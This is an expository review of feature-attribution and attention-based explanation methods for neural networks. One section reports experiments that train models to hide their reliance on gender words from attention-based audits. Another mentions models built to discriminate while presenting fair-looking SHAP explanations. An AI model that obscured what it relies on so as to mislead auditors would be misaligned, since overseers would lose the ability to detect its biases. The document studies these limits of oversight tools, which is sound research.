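People often take a positive attribution score to mean that raising the input would raise the model's output, and a score of zero to mean that changing the input would make no difference. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that neither inference is valid in general for methods whose scores are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. As an example of such inferences, they cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' survival results.

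### Scores and small changes to the input

A model with one input is enough to show the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the real input is 1. Completeness requires any method's score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$, so the score depends only on the function's values at those two points. Each function below is piecewise linear, and its last segment continues past 1.

| Function | Score | Output if the input rises slightly above 1 |
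|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = x$ | 1 | Rises as fast as the input |
| Rises from 0 to 1.5 at 0.75, then falls to 1 at 1 | 1 | Falls twice as fast as the input rises |
| 0 everywhere | 0 | Stays the same |
| Falls from 0 to −1 at 0.75, then rises to 0 at 1 | 0 | Rises four times as fast as the input |

An attribution score of 1 alone is not enough to determine whether raising or lowering the input would increase the output, nor is a score of 0 alone enough to determine whether small changes to the input would have a large effect or none.

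Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, had already given a similar example. Their model is $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ varies between people with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0, and a person with $x = 1$ gets 2, so the Shapley value of $x$ for that person is +2. That might encourage the person to raise $x$ further, but 2 is the model's highest output, so any change to $x$ would lower it.

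The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. A user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value and the others stay fixed. There are two candidate answers, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The user sees the attribution scores and chooses an answer by any rule, which may include tossing a coin. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the first answer is true, that it chooses the first. Its sensitivity is the same for the second answer. A user who ignored the scores and chose the second answer 30% of the time would have a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for every rule based on complete and linear scores,

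$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

which is no better than guessing.

Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. If a model depends on only one feature, linearity and completeness together fix that feature's score as the model's output minus its output at the baseline.

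The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values more than $\delta$ away, as a blank input or a whole training set normally does. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which is true of ordinary neural networks. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both, because its behaviour far from the input can be chosen to produce that score. A rising model and a falling one can therefore have the same score, and a rule based only on the score cannot distinguish them.

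Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this result does not hold for plain gradients when the change $\delta$ is small enough. The gradient then always shows whether the output is sensitive to the feature, while complete and linear scores still do no better than guessing. The gradient depends only on the function's behavior right at the input, but a complete score also depends on its behavior at the baseline. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too.

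### Worst cases, trained models and tokens

The inequality is a worst-case result. It shows that every rule fails for some models in a rich class, but not how often a rule fails for the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues first examined how often failures occur in a much simpler class, functions of the form $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

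They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and wine chemistry, and three datasets of small images. For 20 test examples from each dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They used the scores to predict whether raising the feature was better than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The researchers suspect that the networks trained on tables were simpler, so the slope at one point was a better guide to the surrounding area.

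None of these datasets contained text, and the theorem does not apply directly to tokens. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but Shapley values for text usually treat a token as either present or absent. If there were only one token, its score would equal the effect of removing it. With several tokens, interactions can make the score differ from that effect. If the −3 in the toy classifier for "not good" were −4, the Shapley value of "good" would be 2 − 2 = 0, yet deleting the word would raise the output from −3 to −1.

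As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to test it. In their example, the question is whether changing the ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output never changes faster than its input. Trying random changes to the pixels and checking for any change in the output never gives a false positive, and about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of sensitive models. Their formula gives only five runs for a single pixel, but each further pixel multiplies the number by about 2.5. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, which is hard to establish for a large language model. Simpler questions can be tested directly, however. Checking whether deleting one word changes an answer, for example, takes two runs.

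### When a method fails its own axiom

The theorem applies only to complete methods, and Integrated Gradients is not always complete in practice. The proof that it is complete requires the output to change without jumps along the path from the baseline to the input. Nguyen tested this on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many feedforward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. As the input moves along the path, the router can switch to other experts, and the output may jump. Gradients don't capture these jumps. If an output were 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, the gradient would be 0 wherever it existed, so Integrated Gradients would give a score of 0 even though the output had risen by 1.

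Nguyen measured the residual, which is the percentage of the change in the output that the scores do not account for. More steps along the path should bring it towards zero, but over 60 questions the median residual was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. When Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the real input, the residual fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. At 200 steps, it was lower than without fixed experts on 57 of the 60 questions. The same code gave exact scores on a linear model, so a programming error is an unlikely cause. But fixing the experts also changes what the scores explain, because they now describe a model that cannot switch experts as the input moves away from the real one.

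The original scores still ranked tokens usefully. Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their scores, and in a second test restored them in that order. The ranking beat random orders for 91% of generated tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. The size of the residual correlated only weakly with how well the ranking did (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22).

Failing the axiom therefore did not make the rankings useless, but it does limit what we can conclude from the individual scores. Because half of the change is unaccounted for, we cannot say that a word contributed 30% of it. Nguyen overstates the result by calling the rankings correct, since they were only shown to beat a random order. He correctly notes that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to Integrated Gradients on this model, because the method is not complete there, but this is no evidence that the scores predict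 the effect of small changes.

### Shapley values as measures of importance

Other critics accept that Shapley values satisfy their axioms but question whether the axioms describe importance. Kumar and colleagues argue that both ways of defining an absent feature cause problems. The conditional approach, which averages over real data, can credit a feature the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use. Some researchers consider this a paradox, while others welcome it because it can expose a harmless-looking feature that stands in for race.

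Conditional scores also depend on how many features carry the same information. Suppose "not" reaches the toy classifier as two tokens that always occur together, so that either one reveals the whole word. "Good" alone still gives 2, either or both parts of "not" give −1, and "good" with either or both parts gives −2. "Good" now comes first in only a third of the possible orders, where it adds 2, and it adds −1 in the rest. Its Shapley value is (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0, compared with +0.5 when "not" was one token. Each part of "not" gets −1. The score for "good" has changed even though the classifier treats every real phrase as it did before.

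The interventional choice, which fills in reference values, avoids crediting features the model doesn't use but runs the model on inputs that could never occur. Kumar and colleagues describe how other researchers exploited this by building models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones SHAP creates, which made the explanations look fair.

Even when features are independent and the two choices agree, Shapley values can hide differences that people would expect to see. If a model multiplies its inputs together and each input averages zero, every input gets an equal share of the output. For example, if the two inputs are 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each gets 0.5.

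Defenders have mostly responded by making the question more specific. Merrick and Taly, whose work Kumar and colleagues discuss, let the user choose the inputs for comparison, so the scores explain why the model gave one output rather than another. Frye and colleagues proposed counting only orders in which causes come before their effects, so a redundant copy gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on how much the analyst already knows about the causes, but they see a use for Shapley values in narrow settings where the interpretation is clear.

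*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) presents a stronger argument against Shapley values, based on logic. Huang and Marques-Silva look for minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction. The output stays the same whatever values the other features take, and removing any feature from the set would break this guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. Their example has three features that are each 0 or 1, with all eight inputs equally likely. If $x_1 = 1$, the output equals $x_2$, and if $x_1 = 0$, it equals $x_3$.

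For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ guarantee this, so $x_3$ is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 1/8. For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1. $x_1$ is relevant because $x_1$ and $x_2$ together guarantee the output, yet its Shapley value is 0. Learning $x_1$ raises the expected output if only $x_2$ is known and lowers it by the same amount if only $x_3$ is known, so the two effects cancel. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggested that this happens because Shapley values average over sets of features that should not count when explaining a prediction.

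*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that Shapley values and relevance measure different things by arguing that scores which ignore relevance would still mislead people who rely on them. It points out that earlier advocates had promised a score of 0 for any feature with no influence on the prediction. That promise was too loosely worded. The dummy axiom requires a score of 0 for a feature that never adds anything to any set, but $x_3$ does add something when $x_1$ is unknown, so its score of 1/8 is consistent with the axiom. The score misleads only readers who take it to mean that $x_3$ helped to determine this particular output.

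The critics later softened their conclusion. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that anyone could repair the definition and still compute the scores efficiently. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue in *The Explanation Game* that Shapley values can stay if SHAP scores are redefined, and they outline an efficient way to estimate them. A separate problem is that the existing software only approximates Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its rankings with exact ones for 3,200 predictions by small decision trees, and the two orders agreed fully in only 113 cases.

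### Rankings across retrained models

Correlated features raise a separate difficulty when someone trains the same kind of model more than once. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that under a condition common among correlated features, no ranking can have all of these properties:

- Faithful: it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's score for $j$ is higher.
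- Stable: it is the same ranking for every model in the family.
- Complete: it orders every pair of features. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to a total.

The condition is the Rashomon property. It holds if, for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, one model in the family gives $j$ a higher score than $k$ and another does the reverse. Suppose a ranking had all three properties. It would have to put one of the two features first, say $j$. Because the ranking is stable, it would also put $j$ first for the model that gives $k$ the higher score. But a faithful ranking would have to put $k$ first for that model, which is a contradiction.

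Caraker and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The central theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. Their quantitative results also rely on axioms about how models divide importance between features, and the checking exposed two contradictions in an early version of those axioms. Lean can verify that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the Rashomon property holds for a particular set of models.

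Correlation between features does not guarantee that their rankings will be unstable, although the summary of the paper by Caraker and colleagues states that no ranking works "when features are collinear". They trained 50 models on a breast cancer dataset. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places between models 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and swapped only 2% of the time. A loan dataset had three correlated pairs but no unstable rankings. Of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose order flipped in more than a tenth of cases. Unstable rankings are therefore common, but they require features that are similar in importance as well as correlated.

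The theorem concerns a family of roughly equally good models. A single fixed model has one set of scores, so ranking its features by those scores always gives the same order. That ranking is faithful in Caraker and colleagues' sense, which means only that it agrees with the scores, not that the scores reflect what the model computed. However, the ranking may not hold for other models trained in the same way. In a simulation with 25 loan models, the main reason for rejection varied with the model for 43% of the rejected applicants.

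Caraker and colleagues conclude that auditing a single model for reliance on a proxy for race or gender can be no better than a coin toss. That conclusion applies to using the audit to judge the training procedure. If two models rely on different features, their audits can disagree and each be right about the model it examined.

Their remedy is to average the scores over many models and report ties where the order remains unclear. On artificial data, averages of 25 models almost never disagreed about the order of correlated features. For the two measures of tumour size, the same averaging reduced disagreement only from 45% to 30%. The average describes what the models have in common, so it may be wrong about the one model that a company uses.

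Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what one can infer about nearby inputs from attribution scores that are both complete and linear, and it applies to a single model without any retraining. Caraker and colleagues also describe the theorem, mistakenly, as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Integrated Gradients and SHAP can have both properties.

For text, the evidence of instability is preliminary. Caraker and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, five times to classify sentiment, using a different random seed each time, and compared how much attention neighbouring tokens received. The tokens' ranking was unstable for 14.5% of the pairs, including "not" and "bad". When they instead added random noise to the attention weights of ten copies, the figure was 88%, but they did not show that the noisy copies were equally good models. Both tests measured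 attention, which does not satisfy the axioms behind their quantitative results, and they do not claim to have extended the theorem to attention.

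## What attention weights show

A model computes attention weights while producing its answer, so they need no baseline or altered input, unlike Shapley values or Integrated Gradients scores. But each weight is only one factor in what a head copies from a position, and the head is only one part of a layer, so a map of attention weights is a less direct record of what the model used than it can appear.

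### From a weight to an effect

Suppose a head is working on the position after the phrase "not good", which follows a marker that opens the text. With vectors of only two entries, the head's weighted sum might look like this:

| Token | Weight | Vector | Weight × vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0.8 | (−0.25, 0) | (−0.2, 0) |
| "not" | 0.1 | (8, 6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| "good" | 0.1 | (4, −6) | (0.4, −0.6) |
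| Sum | 1 | | (1, 0) |

The marker has eight times the weight of either word, but it adds the least to the output because its vector is so small.

Vectors can also cancel when they are added. The second entries from "not" and "good" are 0.6 and −0.6, which sum to zero. Heads in the same layer can cancel too, because the layer adds their outputs. If a second head copied (−0.8, −0.6) from "not", both heads' maps would highlight the word, but the layer's combined output would contain nothing from it.

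The layer then adds its output to the residual stream. If the state at this position was (20, 10), it becomes (21, 10). Most of the new state carried over from the old one without passing through any head in this layer, so the layer's attention weights don't account for it.

In deeper layers, each position holds information from more than one word. If the first layer copies information from "not" to the position of "good", a later head can put all its weight on "good" and still receive the negation. A word can therefore affect the answer through other positions even when its own position gets almost no weight.

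### The 2019 debate

Researchers first used attention in neural networks for translation, where the weights roughly show which source words each translated word comes from. Many then treated attention weights in other models as explanations. In 2019, three papers tested this practice on text classifiers of an older design. In most of these classifiers, a recurrent network produced a state for every word, one attention layer computed a weighted average of the states, and a final layer turned the average into a label. Such a model has one set of attention weights for each text, whereas a transformer computes a separate set for every head at every position.

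Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explained predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out score, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across datasets that included film reviews, news and hospital records, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out scores. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than attention did with either.

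Noise could explain some of the disagreement between attention weights and gradients, but probably not all of it. Most words in a long text hardly matter, so their ranking by importance is close to random. Yet when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, even though the unimportant words were still there. They suspected that the recurrent network mixed information from the whole text into every state, so the weight on a state no longer applied to a single word. They did not treat gradients as the truth, and acknowledged that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

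They also changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping the words' states fixed. Shuffling the weights often barely affected the output, even when one word had a very high weight. For the review containing *waste*, the median change over random shuffles was 0.006. They then searched each text for weights that differed as much as possible from the real ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01. This search produced the alternative map that emphasised *was*. For many texts, it found weights that were almost as different from the real ones as possible. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, where changing the weights affected positive predictions. They attributed this to a few words that reliably indicate the disease.

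Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by testing whether the weight on a state showed how much that state mattered to the final layer, regardless of which words its contents came from. In classifiers that sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, they set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Zeroing the highest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than zeroing a random one. But in their recurrent models with attention over sentences, neither change altered the predicted class for about 84% to 90% of texts. One likely reason is redundancy. If several sentences each show that a question is about sport, removing one does not change the predicted class, just as occlusion gives a score of 0 to either of two sufficient words.

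Serrano and Smith next zeroed weights from the highest downwards until the predicted class changed, and compared this with zeroing them in order of the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. In every model that mixed context into the words' states, the texts where the gradient order changed the class sooner outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In recurrent models with attention over all the words, the class often changed only after they had zeroed a large share of the weights. It changed much sooner in models that combined each word only with its close neighbours, and sooner still in models that processed each word alone, where the attention order worked about as well as the gradient order or better. These results support Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

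Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but rejected their argument from alternative weights. They argued that a model learns to compute its attention weights jointly with the rest of its computation, so imposing new weights on one text at a time doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. They also objected that a set of attention weights can be one explanation without being the only one. The average film review in one dataset has 179 tokens, and a classifier with two labels reduces them to a single number, so many sets of weights will give the same result.

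"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) proposes four tests of whether attention can serve as an explanation. The simplest gives every word the same weight and retrains the model. On the diabetes task, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, from 0.775 to 0.706. On one news task, it lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960. Where equal weights work this well, the task does not need attention, so finding alternative weights that give similar predictions is not evidence against attention as an explanation.

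The second test retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights stayed similar for short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less surprising.

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary, to copy the first model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. The adversary's weights differed substantially on all four remaining datasets, with little or no loss of accuracy, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found by searching separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter said this should make people cautious about looking for one true explanation in the weights.

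The last test supplies fixed weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify useful words, the simple network should predict the labels better. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
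| Ordinary recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On long film reviews, the adversary was as accurate as the ordinary model, but the simple network predicted less accurately with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. Ordinary attention weights are therefore not arbitrary, because they identify words that help another network predict the label. This is evidence about which words are informative in the data, but it does not establish how much the recurrent model's own prediction depended on the highlighted words, since the model could have obtained the same information from other states.

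### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to give little attention to words that they needed. They added a penalty to the training objective:

$$-\lambda \log(1 - m)$$

where $m$ is the total attention weight on the forbidden words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. They selected the data so that gender words such as "she" and "Mr" helped with the task. A recurrent model was 96.4% accurate with those words and 93.3% accurate without them. The penalty reduced the attention on them from 50.3% to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%, so the model must still have used them.

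Three graduate students then looked at attention maps for 50 biographies from each model and judged whether gender had influenced the predictions. They answered yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00 for the ordinary maps. The study was tiny, but the participants agreed almost perfectly.

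Pruthi and colleagues found that models got around the penalty in two ways on a task where pronouns alone determined the label. The recurrent model moved information from the pronouns to neighbouring words before the attention layer, so it stayed over 99% accurate even when the weights on the pronouns were set to exactly zero after training. A model that processed each word separately could not move information this way. Instead, it learned pronoun embeddings of much larger magnitude, so a tiny weight was enough to pass on their information. Setting those weights to zero reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

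The penalty also worked on BERT, a transformer from 2018. Pruthi and colleagues modified the model so that gender words and other words could not exchange information. Only a special token at the start of the text could draw on both, and the model used that token's final state for classification. On the biographies, the highest weight that any head gave to gender words fell from 99.7% to less than 0.001%, with almost no change in accuracy. An auditor who checked every head separately would still have missed the model's reliance on gender.

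These experiments show that a model can rely on a word even when its attention weight is low. Normal training does not include the penalty they used, so this may not be what attention maps usually do. Apart from the BERT experiments, all these results come from classifiers with one or two attention layers, so their correlations and accuracies should not be applied to current chatbots. The same causes can still apply, since transformers also mix information between positions and copy vectors of different sizes.

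### Attention sinks

In most transformers, a few tokens with little content, called attention sinks, receive a large share of the attention. In chatbots, the main sink is usually the first token, often a marker that opens every text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of heads. Punctuation can also be a sink, and image models have sinks in patches of plain background.

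A common explanation for attention sinks starts from the softmax function, which turns a head's raw scores into weights that sum to 1 even if nothing in the text is relevant to what the head does. With five tokens and equal scores, each token would get a weight of 0.2, and the head would copy an average of five irrelevant vectors. If the first token's score is instead 5 and the others are 0, the first token gets a weight of 0.97. If its vector is also small, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so a large weight on the first token can be a way of switching the head off. Su and colleagues describe newer designs that multiply attention by a gate, which gives a head another way to reduce its output. These designs weaken sinks, as the explanation predicts.

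Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured the effect in LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024. On educational web text, the first token received 71% of the attention on average, but by their measure it contributed only 14% of the attention layers' output. Their table gives the same figures for a smaller LLaMA model, which may be a copying error, though the text also reports them for the larger one.

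The most attended token is usually not the most meaningful one, but it may still be important to the model's output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's vector to zero in layers 2 to 30, and the model became steadily worse at predicting text. If the token only absorbed unused attention, shrinking its vector should have made little difference.

They explain the effect by the direction of the vector, which tends to point away from the vectors of other tokens. In one dimension, suppose that the sink's vector is −0.25 and the average of the others is 1. If the sink has weight $a$, the head's output is

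$$-0.25a + (1 - a)$$

This is 0 when $a = 0.8$, and −0.25 when $a = 1$. The head's output is therefore closest to zero when the other tokens still have some weight and the sink cancels what they add. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same pattern in the model, with the smallest outputs at sink weights well below 1. They argue that sinks suppress the combined effect of many small, uninformative weights. The experiment supports this explanation, but removing a vector from nearly every layer also puts the model in states that did not occur in training, which could cause some of the damage.

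Differences in attention among content tokens can also fail to explain what a model does. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied why models sometimes use a word after being told not to. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6% either way. These are averages over many heads, so a few heads could still differ. But they are evidence against the simple explanation that the model fails because it attends too little to the instruction.

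### Maps of scrambled text

Some attention heads produce maps that seem to reflect grammar or word meaning, for example by linking "Labradoodle" to "dog". In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) wanted to use such links to study how language models represent the relation between a specific term and a general one. As a check, they shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the scores that determine the attention weights, or swapped positions. They report that the maps still looked linguistically structured.

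Comparing attention maps for original and scrambled text is a useful control. If a map looks equally convincing when the words are scrambled, it is poor evidence that the head responds to the relation between them. A plausible explanation for such a result is that the head always attends to the previous token or the first one, which produces the same pattern on any text.

However, the paper gives almost no numbers for this experiment. Its word-embedding experiments report scores for shuffled controls, but the attention experiment doesn't give the number of texts or heads, or define what counted as structured. Its finding is itself a qualitative judgement about maps. It does not show that the original and scrambled maps were equally structured, and a careful measurement might find that some heads lose their pattern while others keep it.

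Abdelhalim and colleagues also compared the state at each position with the embedding of the original token. They report, again without figures, that the similarity fell substantially by the middle layers, and conclude that links between positions in deeper layers cannot be treated as links between words. The warning is sound, but low similarity does not prove that information about the word is lost. A layer could encode that information in a different direction that later layers can still use.

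### Including the vectors

One response to these problems is to measure what a head copies instead of looking at the weight alone. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed multiplying each vector by its weight and taking the length of the result:

$$\|a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}\|$$

For the "not good" example, this gives 0.2 for the opening marker, 1 for "not" and about 0.72 for "good". Kobayashi and colleagues found that the two measures differed greatly for BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a passage, had large weights but contributed little. Its vector tended to be shorter when its weight was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This helps explain an earlier finding that changing the weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions.

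Rare words tended to have longer vectors than common words, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length. The correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06, so a map of weights alone would not show most of the difference in how BERT treats common and rare words.

Length does not capture cancellation. The lengths in the "not good" example add up to 1.92, although the output has a length of 1. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore count only the part of each vector that points in the direction of the output. Writing $v_j$ for $x_j W_{OV}$ and $o_i$ for the output, the contribution weight is

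$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, a_{i,j} v_j \rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = a_{i,j} \cdot \frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o_i\|} \cdot \cos(o_i, v_j)$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The three factors on the right are the attention weight, the relative length of the vector, and how closely its direction matches that of the output. In the example, the contribution weights are −0.2 for the marker, 0.8 for "not" and 0.4 for "good". They always sum to 1, and a negative value means the token's vector points partly in the opposite direction to the output. For a layer with several heads, $o_i$ is the sum of all their outputs, so the scores also account for cancellation between heads.

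In LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contribution weights. Without the first token, attention weights explained 44.9%, and attention multiplied by direction explained 83.4%. These percentages describe how contribution weights relate to their own components, so they do not show that contribution weights predict the model's behaviour.

To test that, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by their average contribution to later positions, set the vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in each layer, and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. They also removed the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little damage if the ranking is good. They ran both tests on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using mathematics problems and web text. Contribution weights consistently did best in both tests, raw attention did worst, and length-based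 measures fell in between. In LLaMA, ranking by contribution weights also allowed more low-ranked tokens to be removed before accuracy on standard benchmarks fell than the other rankings did.

The main comparison left out attention sinks. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. They treat this as a failure of attention to identify important tokens. But by their own test, a ranking is better if removing its top tokens does more damage, so attention weights did identify important tokens. Excluding sinks is reasonable if the question is which words with content matter. The results then support contribution weights as a measure of importance among those words, but not among all tokens.

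Contribution weights can also miss effects on later layers. In the "not good" example, setting the vector for "good" to zero changes the output from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.6). The word's score of 0.4 reflects the change in the first entry but not in the second, which a later layer might use. Testing whether it does requires intervening inside the model, such as by switching off the head.

### Removing differences that have no effect

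*On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argues that attention can explain predictions once researchers remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. For example, if three tokens have the one-entry vectors −1, 0 and 1, the weights (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) both give an output of −0.2. In general, when the number of tokens exceeds the number of entries in a head's vectors by more than one, the weights can change without changing their sum or the output. Current models often have 128 entries per head, so in those models this applies to any prompt of more than 129 tokens.

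Naim and Asher use a projection to remove the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor the weights' sum, and they call the result efficient attention. In the example, this is the part that points along (1, −2, 1), and removing it turns both sets of weights into about (0.43, 0.33, 0.23). They argue that a faithful explanation should support the claim that the prediction would have been different if the weights had been different. Raw weights can fail this requirement because two different sets can have the same effect. Under efficient attention, those sets count as the same explanation with different noise.

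Efficient weights can be negative, so they can't always be read as shares, although the paper also claims to prove the opposite. With the same three vectors, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

The larger problem is that efficient attention gives one set of weights for each output of a head, but later parts of the model can turn different outputs into the same prediction. Jain and Wallace required their alternative weights to preserve the prediction but not the averaged vector before it, so two such alternatives can still differ after the projection. The proof also doesn't cover Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, which was a separately trained model with its own vectors.

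Naim and Asher tested the method on classifiers like those from 2019. Replacing the original weights with efficient ones hardly changed the predictions, as the mathematics implies. To show that different efficient weights lead to different predictions, they replaced every weight $a$ with $1 - a$ before the projection, and the predictions changed noticeably. But unless rescaled, the new weights for a 179-token review sum to 178 instead of 1, which is a much larger change than the model could make by shifting its attention. They also found that efficient weights tend to be more even than the originals, so a heatmap of them would highlight less. They expect their results to hold for modern transformers but did not test any.

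## Tests that remove or change tokens

Attention weights and attribution scores can both rank tokens. Researchers usually check a ranking by removing the top tokens and measuring how much the output changes. The evidence for contribution weights came from a removal test, as did the finding that Integrated Gradients ranked tokens better than chance on a mixture-of-experts model. But removing tokens produces text that nobody would write, so the output may change because the input is strange, not because the removed tokens mattered.

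### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for text classifiers. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to its predicted label for the text $x$. Let $r$ be the top-ranked tokens and $x \setminus r$ the text without them. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

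Comprehensiveness is high if removing the tokens makes the classifier less confident. Sufficiency is low if the classifier stays confident when given only those tokens. A lower sufficiency score is therefore better, although some papers reverse the sign. DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%.

Deletion and insertion curves use every cut-off. If $r_k$ is the top $k$ of $n$ tokens, the curves are

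$$\text{deletion}(k) = f(x \setminus r_k), \qquad \text{insertion}(k) = f(r_k), \qquad k = 0, \dots, n$$

A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early, so the average height should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

Suppose a toy classifier gives these probabilities that the review "funny, never dull" is positive:

| Words present | Probability |
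|---|---|
| funny, never, dull | 0.9 |
| never, dull | 0.8 |
| funny, dull | 0.4 |
| funny, never | 0.3 |
| funny | 0.8 |
| never | 0.4 |
| dull | 0.1 |
| none | 0.5 |

Two attribution methods rank the words differently:

| Measure | never > dull > funny | funny > never > dull |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top word | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Comprehensiveness, top two words | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Sufficiency, top word | 0.5 | 0.1 |
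| Sufficiency, top two words | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average height of deletion curve | 0.65 | 0.575 |
| Average height of insertion curve | 0.65 | 0.625 |

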